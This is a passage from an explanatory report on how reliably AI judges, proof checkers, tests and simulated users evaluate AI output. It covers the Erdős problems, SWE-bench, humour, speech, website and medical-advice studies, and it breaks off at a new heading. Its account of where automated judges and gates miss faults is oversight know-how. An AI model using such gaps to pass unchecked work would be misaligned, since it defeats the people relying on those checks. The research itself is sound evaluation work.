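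A stronger judge would make no difference if the gate does not use its output. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories to the rubric and connecting them to the gate. They also propose showing the judge the cart before and after each turn, because some faults are visible only when turns are compared. For example, "just confirm my order" may refer to a proposal made three turns earlier. They have not tested these changes, and they expect the new categories alone to catch few of the faults that span several turns.

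A judge's verdict can also fail to reflect a finding in its own explanation. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of chatbot memory, a linguist reviewed two judges' errors and found cases where the reasoning was mostly plausible but the verdict did not follow from it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes an automated auditor that checks whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict. This check can catch a contradiction without new evidence about the case.

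### Evidence never received

None of these repairs helps a judge that never received the relevant evidence. Kumar and colleagues showed how much a source document can help judges, and Guerra and colleagues found a similar effect with answer keys. They had judges, mostly small open-weight models, rate answers already known to be right or wrong. The judges gave one of the top two ratings to 73.3% of the right answers without the key and 97.5% with it. The key also widened the average gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers from 1.59 to 3.30 points on a five-point scale.

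These questions had public answers, so a model that knew more might have managed without the answer key. Access to the evidence is not always enough. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, gave judges the source material for 2,000 pairs of answers. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly regardless of which answer came first for only 55% of the pairs. When evidence is inaccessible, there is no record to give the judge.

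### When the judge shares the system's errors

A judge may have the same gaps in its knowledge as the system it grades, especially if both are versions of one model. This problem is called circularity. If both learned the same false claim about a medicine, the judge will pass an answer that repeats it.

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a judge that is 90% accurate reaches the wrong verdict on 100 of the 1,000 answers. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the system's, about 10 of them will fall on the system's wrong answers, and the judge will catch the other 90. If the two models share most of their errors, 80 of the judge's errors might fall on the system's wrong answers, and the judge will catch only 20 with the same overall accuracy.

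In *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, the computer scientist Laura Dietz warns that a judge gives high scores to a system whose mistakes it shares, so the problem can't be detected from the scores. She recommends giving the judge evidence from outside the model by having human experts decide what information an answer must contain and leaving the model to check whether it is there.

Using a judge from another company should reduce self-preference, but different models can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that one grading model had made with high confidence. Three LLM judges each repeated 80 or 81 of them. The text may have pointed clearly to one verdict, which every judge reached, while the human label reflected something else. In that case, adding more judges would provide no new evidence. The overlap may be lower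 for errors that the grading model made with less confidence.

Judges can also look better than they are when developers test them on text written by models. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a marking scheme and two sets of maths solutions, one by high-school students and one by models playing students. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two or more points on 28.7% of the real students' solutions but only 12.8% of the models'. The other three judges also did better on the models' solutions. On a sample of 50 real students' solutions, a second human marker was never off by that much. Tests in which a model plays the user raise a related concern, because simulated users tend to give generous ratings.

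### Why high agreement can hide missed faults

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. When faults are rare, most of that agreement comes from sound outputs, so a judge can score well and still miss most of the faults. Two annotators read 80 conversations with the coffee-ordering agent. A judge that passed all 80 would agree with one annotator 81% of the time and with the other 89%, without finding any faults.

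Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For a gate that passes everything, the two are equal, so kappa is 0.

Norman and colleagues report that about 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. With the chance rate of one third that they cite, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure also leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. Kappa summarizes all the cases, so a judge can have a respectable score and still miss nearly every fault of one uncommon kind.

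A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the mix of test cases. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines judges that compare answers about images and tend to prefer the more informative one, even when it is wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs, but barely better than chance when it was wrong in 50%.

To measure recall, people have to search a sample of outputs thoroughly, including outputs that the judge passed, because otherwise nobody knows how many faults there were to find. A statistical correction can adjust the count when a judge undercounts faults, but not when a judge used as a gate reports none.

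## What do AI judges miss when context goes unstated?

People leave out much of what they know when they write a question or an instruction, sometimes because they could not put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of riding a bicycle. Someone who rides well may have no idea how they keep their balance. Polanyi thought this happens because we can describe what we are attending to, but are often unsure about what we rely on while attending to it. A mathematician concentrating on a problem relies on the conventions of the field in much the same way.

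Other knowledge is easy to state but scattered among many people. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planning an economy takes more than calculation, because no single mind ever has all the relevant facts. Each person knows a few of them, such as which machine in a workshop is idle this week.

Asking people can recover facts like the idle machine, but it works less well for skills or conventions they have never had to describe. An AI judge often receives neither kind of context, so it may approve an answer that fits the question as written but not what the person meant to ask.

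### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, was famous for posing problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 1,179 in early 2026. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems still marked open to Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research. Aletheia includes a verifier, an AI judge that reads proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the verifier passed 212 of the 700 answers.

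Human mathematicians then graded those 212 answers. Most were not specialists in the relevant area, so they first quickly cut the pool to 27 candidates, which a smaller group of experts examined closely. The team could not definitively grade 12 of the answers, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. Only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) correctly answered the question Erdős meant.

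The 137 flawed answers are mostly a test of the verifier's skill, since a competent reader could find the errors in the proofs. Unstated context matters for the other 50, which were valid proofs that didn't answer the question Erdős was asking. The team did not have time to check all 700 answers, so we don't know how many good ones the verifier rejected.

The human graders did not always agree either. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to Problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth thought a step justified by "standard comparison theorems" was too loose. They still disagreed after discussing it, and the team used the answer from a different run in its paper.

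### How a valid proof can miss the point

Feng and colleagues call the 50 proofs "mathematically vacuous", and many of them were trivial. Problem 728, which a different AI system later solved, shows how a question can have a trivial answer. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

The variables a, b and n are whole numbers, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. If we set a equal to n, both sides become n! · b!, so the first divides the second, and the gap is b, which can be as large as we like. Without further conditions, then, the question has a trivial one-line answer. One way to exclude such answers is to require that a and b are at most (1 − ε)n for some ε greater than zero.

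Each step in the one-line answer follows logically, so a judge that checks only the steps will pass it. To reject it, the judge has to work out that a famous mathematician is unlikely to have published a question this easy, and then guess which condition he assumed but didn't state.

Feng and colleagues found that most of the misreadings came from ambiguous terms and notation, so the 50 proofs were not all failures to grasp Erdős's unspoken intent. "Completeness", for example, has a strong and a weak sense, and "convolution" can refer to two different operations. Bloom's website set out which definitions it used, but nobody had given Aletheia this evidence.

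The remaining misreadings came from mistakes or omissions on the website or in Erdős's own writing. Feng and colleagues don't report how many misreadings each cause produced, so we can't say how many of the 50 would have survived if Aletheia had received the definitions.

### When the printed question is wrong

Problem 75 is about infinite graphs, which are networks of infinitely many points joined by lines. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points match. The problem is whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, while every large finite piece of it contains a big set of points with no lines between them.

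Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem from 2020, and its proof was correct. The problem was not trivial, and Bloom's website had copied it accurately from a paper that Erdős published in 1995. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated his own question in that paper. Erdős also asked a stronger version, and Feng and colleagues explain that it omitted the condition that the graph itself have only ℵ₁ points.

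Erdős had stated the problem correctly in two other papers, both cited in the website's entry, so this is a less clear case of tacit intent than it looks. A judge with access to those papers could have compared the three versions, but suspecting that a comparison was needed was harder. Problem 75 had no such sign of trouble as the earlier Problem 124, whose solution followed so easily from known results that people could see something was wrong with the question.

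### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematicians can now write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. This check is far more reliable than an AI judge's reading, but it confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as stated in Lean. Someone still has to decide whether that statement matches the question in ordinary language, and whether the question matches what its author meant.

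Sources disagree about how much formal checking helps. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system for turning written proofs into Lean, cites the 6.5% figure and claims that a complete Lean proof closes the gap. Feng and colleagues say formal checking can't help with misread questions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise warns that proving an encoded or weakened statement does not by itself settle the intended conjecture. We think *LeanMarathon* is right about the 137 flawed proofs but wrong about the 50 vacuous ones. A perfect checker would have left 63 answers, of which only 13, about one in five, answered the intended question.

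Lean users reached much the same view in *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, a discussion Justin Asher started in January 2026. Joseph Myers wrote that formalising the answers could help separate the 137 from the 63, but was less useful for deciding whether a result was interesting. Kevin Barreto, one of the mathematicians on the DeepMind study, had pushed for automatic formalisation. His colleagues rejected it because of the work needed to check that each statement was formalised correctly.

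*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean. Contributors have fixed 291 that did not match their intended meaning. In 252 cases, the original wording was clear but the translation into Lean was wrong. In another 16, the source was wrong. The remaining 23 depended on a convention that the source left unstated. For example, one question about sets of numbers up to N was meant only for large N, a restriction that a specialist would assume but a literal reader would miss.

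Unstated or misprinted context explains about 13% of the known errors. The true share may be higher, because recognizing a missing convention takes someone who knows the field, whereas a Lean expert can correct a bad translation without knowing much about the subject. Unnoticed errors also remain. An audit of 100 statements in the collection found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their source, although only three of those weakened the claim.

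### After the Erdős study

AI mathematics has advanced a great deal since December 2025. Of Aletheia's 13 successes, nine were already solved in the literature, and the team's experts thought none of the other four would merit a research paper on its own. By September 2026, AI had solved three famous Erdős problems (90, 146 and 183), and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) called these solutions a "watershed moment" in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom also chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting open problems for a new benchmark. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four models solved none.

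Even with better provers, someone still has to decide exactly which question to answer. When a problem on Bloom's list had several possible readings, he picked the one that best fitted its "spirit", and he checked each statement that software had translated into Lean. The choice of reading can change the answer. Problem 741, for example, uses "density", a measure of how large a share of the whole numbers a set contains, which has more than one technical definition. An AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under a second. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the problem was still open under a third.

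The Navier–Stokes problem caused less trouble. These equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to whoever settled whether their solutions always stay smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September 2026 about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a proof that the solutions can break down, and another model formalised it in Lean.

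The mathematician Charles Fefferman had written the official description of the problem years earlier, with four precise alternatives, any of which would count as a solution. OpenAI's proof established two of them. Its formal statement was almost word for word the one already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, so the people who found the proof had not written the statement they set out to prove. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

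The wording of the question matters even here. OpenAI's theorem is about a fluid that starts at rest and then has an outside force acting on it. Fefferman's description allowed this, but the theorem does not cover a fluid moving with no outside force, so someone who cared mainly about that case would still not have an answer.

### Code that passes its tests

Software projects also rely on shared habits that no test checks. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, measured how much this matters on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade AI agents' fixes to real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests.

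Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

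Only some of these rejections concern unstated context. The maintainers rejected changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, but also because the code broke something else or did not fix the problem. Better tests could catch more of these last two failures. An AI judge that could read the whole repository might also notice some of the style problems, so the result is better evidence about tests than about AI judges.

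METR cautions that the agents had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. It also expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best models.

Missing context can also lead a grader to reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says that these coding tasks often grew out of long discussions between maintainers and contributors. A test written for the solution they settled on may fail a different solution that meets the description equally well. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of them. OpenAI nevertheless treats such mismatches as a reason to check coding benchmarks rigorously.

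### Questions that depend on who is asking

An everyday question can be as incomplete as one of Erdős's. Malaviya and colleagues, who used the coffee question, supplied the missing context by inventing follow-up questions and answers about the user. People and models compared the same pairs of responses with and without this context, and relied less on surface features such as style when they had it. Because the details were invented, the experiment shows how much a verdict depends on context, but not what any real person wanted.

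The results also suggest that models' default answers suit people in rich Western countries better than people elsewhere. A judge that shares the model's assumptions may see nothing wrong with such an answer.

Local usage can affect a verdict in smaller ways. In British English, "quite good" is often faint praise, while an American may mean it warmly. Suppose a manager calls a report "quite good", and an AI system writes in a summary that the manager liked it. A capable judge probably knows both meanings, but it can't tell whether the summary is right if nothing in its input shows where the manager comes from. Some conventions belong to a single office or family and may not appear in any text a model could learn from.

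Researchers who study search engines have long argued about who should settle such cases. They traditionally test a search engine by having people describe what they are looking for and then mark which documents are relevant. Ian Soboroff, who works on search evaluation for the US government, argues against giving this job to a model. If the model's judgments define the right answer, a search engine that is better than the model will lose points wherever the two disagree. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz have also argued that models cannot replace people in this job.

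Defenders of AI judges reply that they often rank search engines in much the same order as people do. Both sides can be right, because a judge can be accurate on average and still misread many individual needs. The person searching is also an authority only on what they need. A patient can say whether a page answers the question they had in mind, but may not know that its medical advice is out of date.

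In Dietz's own proposal, experts choose the required facts and a model does the matching. This depends on the experts choosing carefully, which she calls the difficult part in *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* because people may simply approve whatever a model suggests. She suggests that people write first and AI then extends their work to similar cases. The idea is promising, but she does not report a test of it.

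### Asking what people meant

The strongest objection to worrying about tacit context is that people can state much of it when asked. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes an example. Kevin Barreto announced an AI-written Lean proof on 4 January 2026. The website's wording of the problem was vague, and people on its forum agreed that the proof settled only one version. After they identified the version they thought Erdős intended, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. A second AI system, Aristotle, produced a formal proof on 6 January.

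AI systems can also help find the gaps. The *Formal Conjectures* project regularly runs automated provers on its open problems, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. Several attempts to formalise Problem 978 led to a new version with conditions that the original had left out. Bloom now regularly corrects his website in response to such findings. Feng and colleagues are therefore a little too pessimistic about formal methods. A proof checker cannot determine what an author meant, but a suspiciously easy proof is a good reason to check whether the statement matches the author's intent.

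A chatbot can also ask its user a question before it answers. It could offer two readings of a request and explain how the answer would differ, which may be easier for the user than listing every relevant fact in advance. A judge grading a stored transcript usually can't ask, because the user has gone. It could still flag that the answer depends on something the judge doesn't know, instead of returning a confident score.

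Asking people for the missing context has limits. Nobody can ask Erdős, so the forum's reading of Problem 728 is an informed reconstruction. Somebody also has to notice that a question is needed, which for Problem 75 took outside experts. And people may be unable to answer, for the reason Polanyi gave. A maintainer may not be able to list everything that makes code fit a project, but can often point to what is wrong with a particular change. METR's maintainers gave a reason with each rejection. Records of such reasons could give a later judge examples to work from, even when nobody can write down the rule.

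## How well can a model judge what people will perceive and feel?

People often can't explain why a joke is funny or a voice sounds wrong, but they can usually report that it is. An AI judge of jokes, voices, stories or websites has to predict those reports. Evaluators don't need to settle whether the model has experiences of its own. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people born with limited vision responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. It is therefore possible to predict a reaction without sharing the experience behind it.

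### Words for smells, sounds and movements

Xu and colleagues tested how well models predict what people associate with words. They took about 4,442 words that people had already rated and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate them under matching instructions. Seven of the scales were non-sensory, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned movement of a body part, such as the hand or torso.

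The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's as closely as another person's ratings did. The models reached this standard in 16 of 28 non-sensory comparisons, 4 of 24 sensory ones and 2 of 20 movement ones. GPT-4 accounted for all six sensory and movement successes.

A second test compared which words the models and people treated as similar (pasta is closer to noodles than to roses, for example). For the two GPT models, the correlation with people was about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, and 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower both on the sensory scales and for movement.

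Training on images seems to help. OpenAI and Google trained GPT-4 and Gemini on images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. GPT-4 and Gemini improved on the earlier models most on scales that people associate with sight, including touch. The strength of that association explained 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini. On sight and touch, GPT-4 matched individual people better than they matched each other. The models in each pair also differed in other ways, so images may not account for all of the improvement, and all four models are now old.

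Qiu (2025), by contrast, reports that human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction alone. Both findings could be right if text conveys most of how concepts relate to one another but less of what it is like to smell or lift something. An AI judge usually has to predict how people will react to something new, which is harder than rating the word "flower".

### Fiction

For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human readers and an AI judge rated the stories for creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who had written them. The readers rated the two groups about equally, clearly preferring the AI stories only on authenticity and elaboration. The judge preferred the AI stories on all eleven qualities and gave every AI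 story full marks for creativity.

The judge's ratings of the human stories varied more, so the researchers could compare its ranking of them with the readers' ranking. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, which depends partly on length and visible detail. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Readers tended to find surprising stories creative, but the judge's creativity scores were unrelated to its surprise scores.

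Readers also disagree with one another, so even an excellent judge would not correlate perfectly with their ratings. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier study in which readers and models rated the psychological depth of stories. Agreement between readers was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correlation between models' and readers' ratings averaged 0.51 and was highest for empathy, at 0.68. These are different statistics, so they can be compared only roughly. The survey also reports that AI judges rank story-writing systems much as people do, but their ratings of individual stories match people's only moderately or weakly.

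An AI judge did better in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), agreeing with people 89.9% of the time on a sample of 100, while people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. The judge did slightly worse than people on measures of quality and slightly better on those of diversity. One reason is that the researchers compared the judge with the annotators' combined verdict, in which some of their individual quirks cancelled out.

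### Humour

Oogiri is a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny answer to a prompt. One prompt is a taxi driver who has "awakened", and in one answer to it he offers to make the traffic jam disappear. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) gathered eight kinds of answer to each of 200 prompts, half of which were pictures. Some answers came from people and some from models. One kind was a popular answer to a different prompt. Four native Japanese speakers and three models rated each answer from 0 to 4, using the same instructions.

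The models' ratings of overall funniness correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4. People rated answers to the wrong prompt 0.7 on average, while the models rated them between 2.2 and 3.3. The models did rate deliberately serious answers as unfunny. People's funniness ratings correlated most closely with how relatable an answer was, while the models' correlated most closely with novelty.

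The high scores for irrelevant answers look like a lack of skill, because the models had both the prompt and the answer. It is harder to say how well a judge should do on finer distinctions, because people disagree so much about jokes. For *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, and all three agreed on only 31.7% of them, compared with 25% expected by chance. The AI judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of the pairs, compared with about half expected by chance.

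*HumorRank* (2026) tested an AI judge on 90 pairs of jokes in which both jokes were funny. It found no significant difference between how well people agreed with the judge and how well they agreed with each other. With so few pairs, the study could have detected only a large difference. People also barely agreed with each other, so matching their level of agreement is not very impressive.

### Speech

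A judge of speech can work from a transcript, a written description of the sound, or the recording itself. In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) had people rate how human-like synthetic conversations sounded, with about seven raters per recording in the main set. The researchers then compared several automated judges' ratings with the average human rating.

| What was compared with human ratings | Correlation, main test set | Correlation, speech from a different system |
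|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the recording | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given written measurements of the sound | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GSRM, given the recording after training on human ratings | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| One half of the raters, compared with the other half | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Gemini did better with a written description of pitch, loudness and timing than with the recording. Besides having access to the sound, the judge had to pick out the features that matter to listeners. GSRM, a fairly small model, learned from human ratings to do this much better.

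Shen and colleagues treat 0.53 as the upper limit for a judge. A very good judge could in principle exceed it, because the average of all raters is less noisy than the average of half of them.

They also used GSRM's scores as the reward for training a speech model. People then found the retrained model more natural in 82% of comparisons and the original more natural in 12%. This is good evidence that a model can learn enough about listeners' reactions to improve a product, even though it predicts their ratings imperfectly.

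AI judges and human listeners may respond to different features of speech. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six speech judges and asked 15 people to compare some of the same kinds of recordings. When two recordings had the same meaning but one used fuller wording, the judges preferred the fuller one 71% of the time and the listeners 55%. The judges slightly preferred a happy delivery to a neutral one, while the listeners preferred neutral. Both groups preferred louder recordings and disliked sad ones, the listeners more strongly in the case of sad ones. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict.

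A judge that reads only the transcript may also mispredict which spoken reply people will prefer. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group of people read 100 pairs of chatbot replies and another group hear them in a synthetic voice. About nine people rated each reply in each form. The two groups preferred the same reply in only 53 of the 100 pairs, which is close to chance. They agreed more often when their preferences were strong, so some of the reversals are probably noise between replies of similar quality. But hearing the replies instead of reading them also shifted preferences in different directions for different prompts, so a judge could not correct for it by adding a fixed amount.

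### Websites and apps

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with software experts on 654 pairs of AI-built websites. The experts used a detailed rubric and agreed with the reference verdicts 84.6% of the time. The best AI judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with those verdicts 70.3% of the time when it had both the source code and a screenshot of each site, 69.6% with the code alone, and 60.6% with the screenshots alone.

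An AI agent that operated the websites also scored 60.6%. It graded sites one at a time, which is harder than comparing two. GPT-4.1 scored about the same (60.9%) when it graded the same way from code and screenshots. The agent sometimes failed to navigate a site and then reported that a working feature was broken. Newer agents are much more capable, so these scores are probably out of date.

Training can also help. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) built copies of popular websites and had a coding agent add usability faults to some of them. They also had 17 people with design experience compare pairs of copies without added faults. Agents trained on this material were 22.6% better than the original models on a standard measure of accuracy, and the best outperformed much larger commercial models.

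AI judges seem to do best when someone has written down what makes an interface good. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), a model found 73% and 77% of the usability problems in two apps, while five human experts together found 57% and 63%. Heuristic evaluation means checking a design against established principles, so a model can learn much of what it needs from text.

Predicting where a newcomer will get confused is harder. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) found that models moved through apps more rationally than people, which made them worse at revealing where an app is hard to learn. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated twelve real studies of where people click first on a page, and found that some of the models' clicks and the reasons given for them were seriously misleading.

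*Avenir-UX* (2026) reports that models judging 30 interfaces did moderately well on overall quality but poorly on ease of use. *PerceptUI* (2026) describes a benchmark built from A/B tests, which show different designs to different users. Models could not reliably predict which design had won.

### Whose reaction counts as the right answer?

The 84.6% agreement in *WebDevJudge* depends on the rubric. Li and colleagues first had two experts compare 100 pairs of websites without a rubric. The experts agreed with each other on 65% of the pairs, and with the users who had requested the websites on 53%. Ties caused much of the disagreement, but even without them the experts agreed with each other more often (91%) than with the users (77%).

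Li and colleagues thought that the users' preferences might reflect subjective bias, so they replaced them with experts' verdicts based on the rubric. This makes the benchmark more consistent, but a judge that matches the experts perfectly has predicted how experts apply a rubric, and may still be wrong about which website the user liked. A user who asked for a page to share with friends might care more about its charm than its code. But the experts may have noticed real faults that the user missed.

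As with search results, users are the best judges of what they needed, but not of every fault. Experts don't always agree about what will confuse users. Gao and colleagues note that designers often find different problems in the same interface, and that a problem for one user may not bother another.

### Predicting an average and predicting a person

Many of the better results above come from predicting an average or a majority verdict. This is easier than predicting one person's reaction, because individual differences partly cancel out when we combine ratings. If r is the reliability of one person's rating, the reliability of an average over k people is

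R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated, rather than from differences between raters or from noise. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, the reliability of one person's rating, r, was 0.24 for people who read the replies. With about nine raters per reply, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average rating a reliability of 0.74, which matches the study's result. For people who heard the replies, r was 0.31 and the average had a reliability of 0.81.

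Suppose a model perfectly predicted the part of the reaction to written replies that people share. Its correlation with the nine-person average would be about √0.74, or 0.86. Its correlation with one randomly chosen reader's ratings would be only √0.24, or 0.49. The same predictions would look excellent in the first test and mediocre in the second.

*DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of generated speech with several speakers, shows the same pattern. On all six qualities rated, its AI judge agreed more often with the listeners' most common verdict (66–82% of the time, depending on the quality) than with individual listeners (65–73%).

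An accurate average can also hide a bad reaction. Suppose 100 people rate a joke about old age on a greeting card. Ninety-five of them give it 4 out of 5, but five who have recently lost a parent find it cruel and give it 1, so the average is 3.85. A second joke gets 4 from 85 people and 3 from the other 15, which also averages 3.85. A judge that predicts 3.85 for both jokes gets both averages exactly right, but its scores don't show that the first joke will hurt someone.

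We could ask the judge for more than an average. A good model might well predict that the first joke could upset bereaved readers, because many people have written about grief. Models can also give some indication of when people will disagree. Broukhim and colleagues found that when GPT-4o gave two replies similar ratings, people tended to agree less about them. But similar ratings don't show who will react badly or why. The judge can't account for a particular customer's bereavement unless someone supplies that fact, and it has less evidence about reactions that few people have described.

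Small panels of people can miss rare reactions too. If 5% of people would react badly to an output, a random panel of nine has a 63% chance of including none of them, and a panel of four has an 81% chance. Even when one such person is on the panel, the final label may leave out their reaction. *DRAMA-Eval*, for example, calculates its consensus score from the most common verdict, and only where at least two people gave it. This is a sensible way to reduce noise when comparing speech systems, but a judge can match the consensus perfectly and still miss every reaction that only one listener had.

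## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

An AI judge of jokes or speech rates finished items, but a chatbot or customer-service agent produces nothing to rate until someone talks to it, and its output depends on what that person says. Recruiting people for every test takes time and money, so developers often use a simulated user, a language model prompted to act as one.

The developer first writes a private brief covering who the user is, what they want, what they know and how they should behave. The simulator reads the brief and sends an opening message. Software then passes messages between the simulator and the system under test until the simulator ends the conversation. In τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, one brief describes a customer who wants to exchange a luggage set for the same set in red. The agent can look up and change orders, but it must follow the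 shop's policies. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

A simulated user may write the user's turns and also rate the conversation afterwards, as a customer might in a survey. It may do one of these jobs well and the other badly, so we need evidence about both.

### Medical advice for real and simulated patients

The best-known comparison is a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to choose a course of action and name the relevant conditions for up to two scenarios each. Three groups each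 used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

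The control group did about as well as the people who used a model at choosing a course of action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two stages. The models named a relevant condition in 66–73% of their conversations with people, depending on the model. The average success rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the written scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the person's answer.

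Part of the first drop came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

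The second drop came from what people concluded from the conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. People named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. A judge might reasonably pass a conversation because the transcript contains the right diagnosis, even though the transcript doesn't show whether the patient believed it.

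To simulate patients, Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same scenarios and told it to use lay language, invent no symptoms and assume no medical knowledge. The simulated patients reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions but none of the drop in choosing a course of action, where they scored about the same as the models alone.

Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios would cause people trouble. Bean and colleagues used a regression to compare real and simulated scores scenario by scenario. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. For naming conditions, there was essentially no relationship, with slopes of −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for the three models. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. These estimates are imprecise because each rests on ten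 scenarios, so the trial could have missed a modest relationship. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

### Trials with newer models

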